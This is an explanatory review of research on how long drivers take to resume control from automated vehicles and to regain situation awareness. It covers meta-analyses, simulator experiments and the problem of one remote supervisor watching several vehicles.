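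Gold and Bengler, in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles*, explain that a fair comparison between manual drivers and drivers taking over from automation requires the hazard to become visible to both groups at the same moment. Researchers can hide it behind another vehicle, as in the BMW experiment, or make it appear suddenly in the simulator. Otherwise, a manual driver watching the road may spot the hazard from far away and have several more seconds to deal with it.

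#### Slow hands or lost awareness?

Even in a fair comparison, the cause of the supervisors' delay is unclear. Pipkorn points out that when the takeover request and the hazard arrive together, a driver coming out of automation has to put down the tablet and reach for the wheel before doing anything else, whereas a manual driver can act at once. The delay therefore includes both the time these movements take and any effect of having lost track of the traffic.

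Automation made little difference in her own test-track experiment, where drivers had five to six seconds to make these movements before they could see the hazard. They had also encountered the same roadworks before, which would have helped them. Even so, her result suggests that much of the delay in experiments like Gold and colleagues' comes from physical preparation.

Lost time may not be the only problem. Drivers coming out of automation with seven seconds available had between 3.4 and 3.9 seconds left when they first steered or braked. Manual drivers with five seconds available had a similar amount left, about 3.8 seconds. Yet the first group's accelerations during the manoeuvre reached 5.67 metres per second squared on average, compared with 2.89 for the manual drivers. If lost time were the only problem, the two groups should have manoeuvred about equally hard. The groups were tiny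 and individual values varied a lot, so this only hints that something besides a slow response was wrong.

### From the tablet to the brake

Gold and colleagues filmed the drivers and tracked their eyes, so they could time each step of the takeover separately. They defined the first input as the first deliberate manoeuvre, meaning a movement that turned the steering wheel by at least 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal at least 10 per cent of the way. They treated anything smaller as steadying the car. Many later researchers adopted this definition.

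| Average time after the request | 5 seconds available | 7 seconds available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s | 0.2 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s | 0.3 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | 1.04 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | 1.38 s |

In the figures that Lu and colleagues quote from this experiment, drivers first looked in the side mirror, which they need to do before changing lanes, after about three seconds. Drivers who had only five seconds began steering sooner than that on average, so some of them may have begun to swerve before checking whether the next lane was free. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder. The experimenters had left the middle lane empty, but Gold and colleagues say that a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions in both groups.

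The last column of the table shows that giving drivers two more seconds barely changed how fast they looked up or took hold of the wheel, but delayed their first braking by about a second and their first steering by more. They spent most of the extra time with their hands on the wheel, before braking or steering. Looking up and grabbing the wheel seem to be close to reflexes, while drivers seem to partly choose when they first brake or steer.

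Drivers who had more time also braked less and steered more. Gold and colleagues interpreted heavy braking as a sign that a driver lacked the time or awareness to choose properly and slowed down to gain time. Three of the drivers given five seconds either stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

### What 129 studies found

A single experiment with usable data from 28 drivers can't show how takeover times vary with the alert, the traffic or the driver's other activities. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies published from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

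Most of that range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one of the fastest studies, participants had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, drivers saw a 60-second countdown before they had to take over, and they used about 20 seconds of it. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, and a car designer who quotes "2.7 seconds" as the human takeover time is averaging over both.

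The most trustworthy results come from studies that compared two conditions in the same experiment, because everything else stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| A handheld device for the other task | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
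| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s |
| A visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual-only alert | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and visual-only alerts rest on five or fewer studies each. The others are statistically significant.

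A visual alert works badly because a driver looking at a phone may not see it. Once the alert includes sound or vibration, refinements make little difference to how quickly drivers respond. For example, alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not speed up responses, although they may help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

The effect of handheld devices also has a physical explanation, since a driver has to put the phone down before taking the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that moving the arms back takes longer than noticing and processing the alert. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, supports this explanation, as tasks that occupied the eyes, mind and hands delayed takeovers more than tasks that occupied only the eyes and mind. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between drivers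 who held the tablet and those who used the screen in the console, but with so few drivers they could easily have missed one.

Talking on the phone may even help. Gold and Bengler describe an experiment by Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby (2012) in which drivers of an automated car braked sooner if they were making a call than if they had nothing to do. The researchers thought the call had kept them more alert, which fits a finding by two of them that an idle drive produces passive fatigue. Even so, this would be a poor reason to advise drivers to make calls.

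#### Why longer budgets bring slower responses

People take over more slowly when they have more time. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds in studies that allowed 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds respectively. On average, drivers therefore used between 38 and 51 per cent of the time allowed.

Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction Summala drew for manual drivers, between how quickly people can respond and how quickly they want to. A driver with ten seconds to take over may sensibly check the mirrors and adjust her seat first, which makes her measured takeover slow. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that engineers shouldn't necessarily aim for short takeover times.

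The same distinction may explain why age has no consistent effect. Older people have slower simple reactions, but if most takeovers happen well within a person's physical limits, a more cautious driver can be just as quick. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) collects conflicting results from individual experiments. In one, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, against 3.61 for younger ones. In another, the two age groups took almost equally long.

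### Working through the regression

The comparisons above change one condition at a time. Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression to all 520 averages to estimate the effect of several conditions together. It predicts the natural logarithm of the takeover time by adding a number for each condition that applies.

The reference case is a driver under conditional or higher automation who is doing a visual task without holding a device. She hears a request to take over in an urgent situation and doesn't have to account for other traffic.

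```
starting value                      1.0620
Level 3 or above                   +0.2850
audible request                    −0.2129
visual task                        +0.0975
high urgency                       −0.4658
                                   -------
ln(takeover time)                   0.7658

takeover time = e^0.7658 = 2.15 s
```

If she is holding a phone, the sum rises by 0.2310 to 0.9968, and the predicted time rises to 2.71 seconds. If she must also consider other traffic, the sum rises by another 0.1821, and the predicted time rises to 3.25 seconds.

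Because adding logarithms multiplies the times, the phone makes every takeover about 26 per cent longer instead of adding a fixed delay. The increase is 0.56 seconds in the urgent case and about 0.9 seconds in a case of low urgency, where the predicted time without a phone is 3.43 seconds. The direct comparisons may have given a larger effect of 1.33 seconds partly because they included less urgent situations, though they also came from a small number of studies.

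The regression also estimates how much studies differ because of factors it leaves out, such as driving speed, how loud the alert was and how tired the participants were. This variation has a standard deviation of about 0.37 on the logarithmic scale (a variance of 0.1357), so about two-thirds of studies that match the reference case should have averages between 1.5 and 3.1 seconds. Only urgency has an effect larger than that standard deviation. The regression is therefore useful for judging which conditions slow people down, but a manufacturer can't use it to predict how long takeovers in a new car will take.

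### Is Level 2 faster than Level 3?

The average takeover time was 2.14 seconds in the 62 results for partial automation (Level 2) and 2.80 seconds in the 458 results for conditional automation and above. Letting drivers look away may not account for the 0.66-second difference.

The two kinds of study differ in much more than the driver's role. A Level 3 car must warn its driver in good time, so researchers studying Level 3 tend to give longer time budgets. They also more often give participants another task. Longer budgets make people respond later, so Level 3 response times would be longer even if looking away did no harm.

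When researchers tested conditions with and without a takeover request in the same experiment, the request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Comparisons across studies can misleadingly suggest the opposite, since results averaged 2.75 seconds in studies with a request and 2.40 seconds in studies without one.

The regression removes some of this confusion by holding other conditions constant. Its prediction for the reference case falls from 2.15 to 1.62 seconds if the car has Level 2 automation, so a gap of about half a second remains. Some of that gap could still be an effect of the time budget, because the regression sorts urgency into only three broad bands. It classes every budget of up to eight seconds as highly urgent, although average times in Eriksson and Stanton's review differed by almost two seconds between budgets of three and seven seconds.

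The comparison also has limited practical use, because Level 2 drivers can be quicker on average and still be in more danger. They may have to notice the problem without a takeover request, and an average takeover time leaves out drivers who never noticed it.

### The slow drivers behind an average

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no single takeover time applies to all situations. They also note that takeover times are skewed, with most drivers taking a similar amount of time and some taking much longer. A car has to be safe for these slower drivers as well as average ones.

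In one of the listed experiments, young drivers took over in heavy traffic with no other task to distract them. They took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. To see how individual times could vary around this average, suppose they follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. This is a common choice for response times because it excludes negative values and has a long tail of slow times.

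```
σ² = ln(1 + (1.17 / 3.52)²) = 0.105        σ = 0.324
μ  = ln(3.52) − 0.105 / 2   = 1.206

99th percentile = e^(1.206 + 2.326 × 0.324) = 7.1 s
```

Half the drivers would respond within 3.3 seconds and 95 per cent within 5.7, but one in a hundred would need more than 7.1 seconds. At 120 km/h, the average driver covers 117 metres before the first input, and a driver who takes 7.1 seconds covers about 237. If the car gave everyone seven seconds, roughly one takeover in ninety would reach that limit without any driver input.

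That percentile comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, not from a measurement in the experiment. A normal distribution with the same average and spread would put it at 6.2 seconds. The calculation also covers only people like those in the experiment, who were awake and had nothing else to do. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from far more extreme cases, such as sleeping drivers, and that their averages can't show how often these occur.

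Across the studies, conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. So anything that raises the average, such as a handheld phone, probably delays the slowest drivers more than the average driver.

### When nothing is urgent

Most experiments make people take over just before a crash. In ordinary use, many takeovers would be routine, such as when the car approaches the driver's exit.

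*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied these routine takeovers. According to a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in Claims Journal, 26 people drove a simulated motorway at 70 mph, with and without another task, and received requests to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Drivers doing another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

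A driver who takes 25 seconds when nothing is wrong might take two in an emergency, so these times don't measure how quickly people can respond. The slow drivers probably saw no reason to hurry. They are unlikely to have been absorbed in another activity, because requests came less than a minute apart.

The long times still matter. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that drivers without time pressure take 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer, at the median, than drivers under pressure. If a car gave drivers only as much time for a routine exit as people need in an emergency, many would have to hurry unnecessarily. Eriksson and Stanton warn that such drivers may swerve or brake harshly, which is acceptable to avoid a crash but otherwise creates a hazard. In a statement on the research, the University of Southampton advises designers to look at the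 range of times, not just the average.

### How far to trust the figures

Later research has not produced more precise estimates than Zhang and colleagues', and some of it conflicts with theirs. In a more recent meta-analysis of 51 studies, longer time budgets again lengthened takeovers and alerts shortened them. But takeover times were about 11 per cent shorter for each step up in traffic volume, and about 37 per cent longer when requests were urgent.

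Direct comparisons support Zhang and colleagues on traffic. In the experiment behind the 3.52-second average, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.32 seconds in medium traffic, with only the traffic changing. The effect of urgency is harder to determine because the two analyses may use different definitions of it. Still, Gold and colleagues varied only the time available, and their drivers responded sooner when they had less time.

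Response times are also confusing because researchers measure them differently. Some stop timing when the driver presses a button to switch off the automation, others when the driver first moves the wheel or pedals, and others only when the driver makes a deliberate manoeuvre. None of these actions shows that the driver has understood the traffic, which can take considerably longer.

#### People who never respond

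A driver who hits the obstacle without touching the controls has no takeover time, so researchers leave her out of the average. Suppose 100 drivers each have five seconds before they reach an obstacle. Ninety respond, after 2.5 seconds on average, and the other ten crash without responding. The reported average is 2.5 seconds. If those ten would have responded after eight seconds, the average for all 100 would be 3.05 seconds.

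This omission also makes the link between time budgets and takeover times look stronger than it is, because a study with a three-second budget cannot record a four-second takeover. But the omission doesn't account for the whole link. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers given five seconds typically braked with almost three seconds left, so the limit did not keep their average down.

The problem is probably worst for partial automation, because a takeover time can't describe a driver who sees the hazard and waits for the car to act. In Pipkorn's test-track experiment, a third of the supervising drivers crashed, and some of them never tried to steer. All but one participant visibly reacted with surprise, so they had apparently seen the object. Those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to avoid it.

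#### Rehearsed takeovers

People take over about a second faster the second time, and in 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions. Gold and Bengler found that the improvement persisted even when the second event looked slightly different. Testing each person only once avoids this practice effect but requires many more participants. Gold and colleagues tested each driver only once, although the drivers had already heard the takeover request in a practice drive.

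Real drivers are more like participants in their first trial than in later ones. A commuter who has to take over once in 100 days will have had little practice, and she won't have a researcher nearby to remind her that something is about to happen. Many published average response times are therefore likely to be too short for her.

#### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator may feel less need to hurry because a crash can't hurt them, so their times could be longer than on the road. They also know that someone is watching them and that the experiment has a purpose, which could make them quicker than on a dull drive. Zhang and colleagues expect simulators to show correctly which conditions slow drivers down, but not necessarily how many seconds drivers take.

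Times were shorter in the largest dataset from real roads. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded while testing automated vehicles. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, but the overall average was 1.14 seconds, so the manufacturers with fast times must have supplied most of the cases.

Companies pay test drivers to watch the car and expect it to fail, so they are already on the loop when a problem arises. Their response time of 1.14 seconds is close to what Summala reported for people driving by hand. It is better evidence about attentive supervisors than about drivers who must first put down a phone, so it doesn't show that simulators exaggerate takeover times for ordinary people.

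## How long it takes to understand the scene again

A driver who touches the brake a second after a takeover request has noticed that something is wrong but may not know what is beside or behind him. In an experiment with artificial fog, Louw and colleagues recorded two response times for each driver. Takeover time ended when the driver switched off the automation by pressing a button, braking or turning the wheel more than 2 degrees. Action time ended when the driver began a manoeuvre clearly intended to avoid the car ahead.

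The researchers needed both measures because many drivers touched the wheel or the brake pedal without going on to swerve or brake hard. To find where the real manoeuvre started, they looked for a clear peak in the steering or braking signal, traced the signal back to where it began to rise, and checked each case by hand.

| What drivers experienced during automation | Automation switched off | Avoiding action begins | Gap |
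|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 3.70 s | 4.95 s | 1.25 s |
| Clear view and a spoken memory task | 4.11 s | 4.93 s | 0.82 s |
| Light fog | 4.13 s | 4.68 s | 0.55 s |
| Heavy fog and a quiz on the screen | 4.39 s | 4.96 s | 0.57 s |
| Heavy fog | 4.53 s | 5.10 s | 0.57 s |

The times are measured from the alert, which came three seconds before the car ahead braked. Drivers with a clear view switched off the automation sooner than drivers coming out of heavy fog, but then took more than a second to respond to the other car. The drivers coming out of fog responded more quickly once they had taken over. A designer who judged these drivers by takeover time would therefore see a delay that had no measurable effect on when they avoided the hazard.

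How quickly a driver acts doesn't show what they know about the rest of the traffic. To measure that, researchers have asked people to reconstruct the scene or watched whether they look for dangers that have not yet appeared.

### Rebuilding the traffic from memory

Lu and colleagues obtained the most detailed figures by having people watch motorway clips and place the cars on a plan view. Each participant watched 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The clips showed the view from a car, including its three mirrors, as it travelled in the middle lane at 28 metres per second. The other cars stayed in their lanes at constant speeds.

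Some traffic scenes are easier to remember than others, which could distort a comparison between short and long clips. The experimenters therefore showed the same scenes to two groups. For each scene, one group saw a longer clip than the other, but both clips ended at the same moment. In 23 of the 24 scenes, the group with the longer clip judged relative speeds better. It also did better in at least 20 scenes on the number of cars, their distances and their overall pattern.

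#### Scoring the reconstruction

To score distances, a program compared every possible matching of placed cars to real cars and used the one with the smallest total distance. If a participant had left out a car, the program matched it to one she had already placed.

Suppose a driver has one car 30 metres ahead in her lane, a second 25 metres behind in the left lane and a third 60 metres ahead in the right lane. She places the first 20 metres ahead and the second 40 metres behind, both in the correct lanes, and forgets the third. Her errors on the first two are 10 and 15 metres. The program matches the forgotten car to the one she placed 20 metres ahead, which is 40 metres along the road and one 3.5-metre lane across from the forgotten car's actual position.

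```
total distance error = 10 + 15 + √(40² + 3.5²) ≈ 65 m
```

The scoring for relative speed was simpler. Participants marked each car as slower than their own, equally fast or faster. An answer one category off counted as one point of error, and confusing slower with faster counted as two.

People tend to underestimate distances in computer animations, which inflates the distance error even when they have understood the layout. The researchers therefore added a geometric-difference score. They joined the real cars into one polygon and the placed cars into another, then plotted how the direction of the line changed around each outline. After scaling both outlines to the same length, they measured the area between the two curves. Identical shapes score zero. If the driver in the example had remembered all three cars but put each at half its true distance, her distance error would be about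 58 metres, but her geometric difference would be close to zero.

The two scores measure different parts of scene geometry. A driver with a low geometric difference knows roughly how the cars are arranged, but she may still badly misjudge how much room she has. Putting a car in the wrong lane has little effect on either score, because lanes are only a few metres apart and the cars were spread over as much as 200 metres of road. That is a serious weakness for a driver about to swerve, so it helps that the researchers analysed sideways errors separately.

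#### Position before speed

| What participants had to reproduce | Clip length beyond which they showed no significant improvement |
|---|---|
| Position across the road | 3 s |
| Number of cars | 7 s |
| Overall arrangement (geometric difference) | 7 s |
| Distances | 12 s |
| Relative speeds | None found: still improving between 12 and 20 s |

People seem to locate the cars around them before they work out how those cars are moving. Eye-tracking data from 21 participants fit this order. Between two and four seconds into a clip, participants divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. From about seven seconds, they looked mainly at the road and glanced at the mirrors less often. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants first located the cars and then followed individual ones, since speed can only be worked out from a change in position.

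The 20-second result does not imply that drivers need 20 seconds to recognise that a car in their lane is standing still, because no car in these clips differed from the viewer's speed by more than 2.5 metres per second, and some differed by only 1.25. At that smaller difference, a driver would take 48 seconds to reach a slower car 60 metres ahead, and the car's image would initially grow by about 2 per cent per second. Such slow growth is hard to see quickly, but it also hardly matters to someone who must act within five seconds.

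Errors could still be large after they had levelled off. In a later version of the experiment, participants had an average distance error of 47 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent meant placing every car on top of their own. They also got the number of cars wrong by about one, in scenes that nearly always contained five.

Participants also did not know how well they had done. Those who said they had too little time did not reproduce the scene significantly worse than the others. In an earlier pilot, seven people watched clips and pressed a key once they would feel safe taking over. They generally considered 12 seconds enough, but feeling ready may be a poor guide to what a driver has taken in.

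#### Recall and control

Like SAGAT, this method relies on memory, so participants may have known more than they could reproduce. They could forget one car while placing another, and they had to convert a driver's view into a map.

Other features of the experiment probably made the task easier than a real takeover. The participants were young people from an engineering university, where spatial skills tend to be above average, and they knew they would have to reproduce the traffic. None of them was drowsy or had just been using a phone. The cars never braked or changed lanes. Lu and colleagues conclude that drivers may need more time in real takeovers than the participants did.

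Participants watching the clips also couldn't turn their heads to look beside them or feel their car slow down, and the soundtrack was unrelated to the traffic. Having control of the car could also change what people remember, though the evidence conflicts. Gugerty (1997) found that people who controlled a simulated car remembered hazardous vehicles better than passengers did, whereas Mackenzie and Harris (2015) found that people detected hazards more slowly when driving than when watching a video. The clips are therefore better evidence of the order in which people learn about a scene than of exactly how many seconds they need.

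### Adding a car to avoid

Nothing in the original clips required the viewer to do anything. A hazard might help people understand a scene by giving it meaning, just as chess experts remember positions from real games better than random ones. It might also hold their attention so strongly that they miss everything else, as witnesses to a crime sometimes remember the weapon but not the surroundings.

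Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, tested both ideas on 32 people. The hazard clips lasted between 1 and 9 seconds. By the final second, the car ahead had stopped, while the viewer's car was still travelling at 100 km/h. The clips ended with the two cars about 20 metres apart, too close to avoid a collision by braking. Cars in the neighbouring lanes could block a swerve to the left, the right or both. Participants chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene.

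With three seconds or more to look, participants rebuilt the scene about equally well whether or not there was a hazard. With only one second, they misplaced the cars more when there was a hazard. At the end of the one-second clips, 10 per cent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if a car was blocking their lane, compared with 48 per cent if the lane was clear. A driver who looks up just before a collision may therefore learn little beyond the obstacle itself, even though she needs to know about the next lane to avoid it.

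Some timings differed from those in the earlier experiment. In these clips, distance errors did not clearly improve between three and nine seconds. In the hazard-free clips, speed errors fell between one and three seconds and changed little after that. The speed differences between cars were larger this time, about 5.6 metres per second, which probably made them easier to see. This supports the interpretation that the original 20 seconds was the time needed to detect small speed differences. The "7 to 12 seconds" for layout also comes from one set of clips and may not hold for others.

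#### Good decisions from a partial picture

Participants who watched for three to nine seconds decided correctly in about 95 per cent of the hazard-free clips, but in only 75 to 80 per cent of the hazard clips. Watching longer did not significantly improve decisions in the hazard clips, perhaps because the cars blocking the neighbouring lanes became apparent only towards the end.

Most of the wrong decisions were cautious. In clips where a car blocked one or both neighbouring lanes, participants gave 376 answers, 80 of them wrong. In 50 of those 80, they chose to brake although one lane was free. Braking would at least have reduced the force of the collision. They steered towards an occupied lane 16 times and chose to do nothing 14 times.

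Many people also made the correct decision but could not reproduce the reason for it. When a car blocked the left lane, 31 per cent of those who correctly swerved right did not put a car near them on the left. When a car blocked the right lane, about half of those who correctly swerved left omitted it from their reconstruction. They may have seen the car but been unable to say where it was, or they may have followed a habit of overtaking on the left.

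People who judged relative speeds better also tended to make better decisions overall, though the correlation was only moderate, while placing the cars more accurately did not go with better decisions. This is only a correlation among 32 people, but it makes sense, because a gap in the next lane is useful only if it will still be there when the driver reaches it. Relative speed can be the part of scene geometry that people are slowest to learn, and if this result holds up, it is also the part that matters most to their decisions.

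### Looking for hazards that are not yet visible

A stopped car in the lane is easy to notice, but drivers on ordinary roads also watch for latent hazards, places where a danger could develop, such as a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. An eye tracker can record whether a driver looks at these places in time. This tests projection, the third level of Endsley's account, more directly than a map of the surrounding cars does.

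In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues had drivers do a task in a simulated automated car for more than a minute and told them not to glance at the road. The drivers then had to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. Another group drove manually throughout and detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than the drivers given four seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a latent pedestrian hazard as accurately as manual drivers did.

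The experimenters tested no times between six and eight seconds, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that interval. It also applies to drivers who could not look up at all. Drivers who can glance at the road while reading may need less time, but a more complicated street could take longer to understand.

Vlakveld and colleagues gave drivers who were playing a tablet game either four or six seconds' notice before they had to drive manually. Each simulator journey lasted about 45 minutes and included eight latent hazards. Drivers looked at 29 per cent of the hazards with four seconds' notice and 47 per cent with six. The two extra seconds made a large difference, at a stage when many drivers in other experiments already have their hands on the wheel. There was no manual group, so we can't tell how many hazards these drivers would normally have noticed.

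Neither result shows that the drivers understood what they looked at. But drivers who never looked towards a hazard probably did not anticipate it, so these experiments are better at detecting a lack of awareness than at confirming awareness.

### How long driving takes to settle

Some drivers cope with much shorter warnings. Mok and colleagues (2015) returned control to 27 people in a simulator two, five or eight seconds before a lane closure on a bend. The car was travelling at 45 mph, and a voice announced that the automation was off. Three of the nine drivers given two seconds failed to follow the open lane: one left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. All the drivers given five or eight seconds got through.

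These drivers had no other task, and most had been watching the road. The closure was visible, and they only had to follow a line of cones. Five seconds can be enough to steer around a closure but too short to notice what might be behind the roadworks, so the experiment doesn't contradict the finding that drivers need eight seconds to anticipate a hidden pedestrian.

The six drivers who got through with two seconds' warning may not have been driving well. The standard deviation of steering wheel position was about 37 degrees in the two-second group, compared with 14 degrees in the five-second group and 8 in the eight-second group. The difference between five and eight seconds was not significant, although drivers felt much more comfortable with eight. Some drivers given eight seconds were puzzled at first about why they had to take over, because they could not yet see the roadworks.

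Drivers can take far longer to regain full control of the car. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research by Merat and colleagues (2014) and Desmond and colleagues (1998) which suggests that drivers may need up to 20 or 40 seconds before their control is fully stable. A driver can therefore still be driving less steadily than usual after passing the hazard that caused the takeover.

Unsteady steering doesn't prove that a driver has failed to understand the traffic, because he also has to get used to the feel of the car again. Louw and colleagues raise the possibility that drivers coming out of automation misjudge how the car will respond to the controls. If so, a driver could know where the surrounding cars are and still turn the wheel too far.

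Gaze can appear to recover much sooner. In the fog experiment, the groups at first looked at different parts of the road, but the differences disappeared within two seconds of the fog lifting. All of these drivers were coming out of automation, however, so they had begun to look in similar places, but not necessarily where manual drivers would. Drivers may also be slow to check particular places. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment by Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) in which drivers who had been reading or playing games took longer to look at the side mirrors and speedometer than those who had been driving or doing nothing.

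### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Drivers can take back the wheel quickly and still steer poorly. Zeeb and colleagues (2016) found that drivers who had been doing another task put their hands back on the wheel as quickly as those who had not, but strayed further from the centre of the lane, especially after reading or watching videos.

Researchers disagree on how to measure takeover quality. Gold and colleagues treated high acceleration as a sign of a poor takeover. Louw and colleagues compared how sharply each driver braked or steered with how urgent the situation was when he began. Their drivers responded more sharply in more urgent situations, as people driving manually do. On this view, a driver who brakes hard with two seconds left may be braking appropriately but have started too late.

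But drivers can respond strongly enough and still choose the wrong maneuver. All the drivers who crashed in the fog experiment braked without steering, and they started braking too late to stop in time. Drivers may still be able to swerve when it is too late to brake, but only if another lane is clear and they know it is. All the crashes happened in the first critical event each driver met during automation, so practice or the expectation of another emergency may have helped in the second.

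#### The UK government's experiment

The Department for Transport report also presents new results on what people do in non-emergency takeovers. Lacuna Agency, a research company working with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, analysed data from 87 drivers in two simulators. Each driver made eight motorway trips with two to four minutes of automation. On six of the trips, they had something else to do, such as reading a magazine, playing Tetris on a phone or solving a puzzle. The experimenters asked them to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so".

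Takeover times averaged about 3 to 5 seconds, depending on the activity, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. Some drivers took over before they had finished the other activity. Among those playing Tetris on a handheld phone, only 12 per cent at UCL fully stopped and put the phone away, compared with 83 per cent at Loughborough. Drivers at UCL could take control just by touching the wheel or pedals, while those at Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive". Having to speak may have prompted the Loughborough drivers to put the phone down first, but many drivers also had trouble switching the game off, and the Loughborough group was small.

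The researchers tested whether drivers had understood the reason for the takeover by timing how long they took to reach a suitable speed. In one scenario, congestion cleared and drivers needed to accelerate from 37 to at least 45 mph to keep up with traffic. At UCL, drivers who had been holding a phone reached 45 mph 8.7 seconds after their first input, compared with 6.2 seconds for those with no activity. Measured from the takeover request, the times were roughly 13 and 9 seconds. The car needs time to gain speed in both conditions, so the extra delay came from the driver. These averages exclude drivers who never reached the target speed, who made up about 17 per cent of drivers at UCL and 10 per cent at Loughborough across both scenarios.

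Results from the other scenario, in which drivers had to slow down for roadworks, are harder to interpret. Timing started 75 metres before a speed-limit sign, not when the driver took over. Drivers at UCL took 14 to 19 seconds on average to slow down, and those at Loughborough took 3 to 5. A gap that large probably has more to do with the simulators or procedures than with situation awareness. The lane-keeping results are also hard to interpret. At UCL, drivers strayed from their lane on about half of the trips, even when they had been given no other task. No trip was manual throughout, so the researchers could not tell how much of this was due to automation.

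Drivers hardly used their mirrors. Between the takeover request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, they looked at the road ahead for 22 to 24 seconds on average, at the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second and at the rear-view mirror for a quarter of a second. This may be partly because neither scenario required a lane change, but drivers slowing down for roadworks still have good reason to check behind them.

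By contrast, the people who watched clips for Lu and colleagues gave the mirrors about half of their attention in the early seconds, knowing that they would have to indicate where every car was. Their times show how quickly people can learn the layout of the traffic when they try to. Even after 30 seconds, a driver who looks only at the road ahead may not know what is behind her.

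## One supervisor and several machines

A supervisor watching ten cars from a control room first has to find out which one needs help, whereas a driver who hears a takeover request already knows. If two of the ten cars need help at the same time, one has to wait.

Most research on one person supervising several machines concerns drones and ground robots. Researchers have usually asked how many machines a person can supervise, rather than how quickly that person responds. The two are closely connected, because a supervisor with more machines has more to watch and remember, and more problems competing for their time.

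### The five parts of a response

Suppose an automated delivery van stops behind a badly parked lorry and its software can't find a way round. The time before the van gets help has five parts:

1. Noticing: the supervisor realises that this van, out of all the vehicles on her screens, needs help.
2. Waiting: if she is already helping another vehicle, she finishes with that one.
3. Switching: she puts the previous problem aside and turns to the new one.
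4. Learning the scene: she finds out where the van is, what is around it and why it has stopped.
5. Acting: she decides what the van should do and sends the instruction.

Someone with a single machine has no queue and never has to leave one machine to help another. A driver may have to switch from her phone to the road, but she can drop the phone at once, whereas a supervisor who leaves one vehicle to help another may strand the first. Noticing a problem and learning the scene are also harder with several machines. The supervisor has to notice which machine has the problem, as well as that there is one. She was probably not watching the street around the vehicle that needs help while she worked on another, so she may know almost nothing about that street when she turns to it.

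The parts of the delay can overlap. A supervisor absorbed in one vehicle may not notice a second until she has finished with the first. It is then hard to tell how much of the delay was waiting and how much was a failure to notice.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich divide a person's work with each robot into similar steps: selecting a robot, acquiring its context, planning, and expressing the instruction. They leave out the time a robot waits in a queue. They think acquiring context is probably the main limit on how many robots one person can supervise, however capable the robots are.

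They also compare three ways to help a supervisor select the right machine, using the example of a guard watching security cameras. A system that shows each camera in turn chooses for him, but he may miss a fast intruder. If he sees every camera at once, he can choose better, but he has to search, which takes longer with more cameras. Software can instead show him the cameras with the most movement, but in a windstorm it will show him a lot of waving trees.

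Most proposals for supervising cars use some version of the third method, in which the vehicle signals that it needs help. This depends on the software detecting when it needs help, which Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the first serious safety concern with remote assistance. If the software fails to do so, the supervisor gets no signal and has to spot the problem on one of many screens.

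### What switching costs

Psychologists have measured how much switching between very simple tasks slows people down. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, had people alternate between classifying letters and classifying digits in a fixed pattern, so they always knew which task came next. Participants still responded more slowly just after each switch. Extra time to prepare reduced the delay but did not remove it. The delay was only a fraction of a second, which would hardly matter to someone helping a stuck van.

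Returning to an interrupted task can cause more serious problems. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had people repeat a fixed series of steps and interrupted them with a short typing task. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled it. Other kinds of error did not increase, so people could still do each step but had lost their place in the series.

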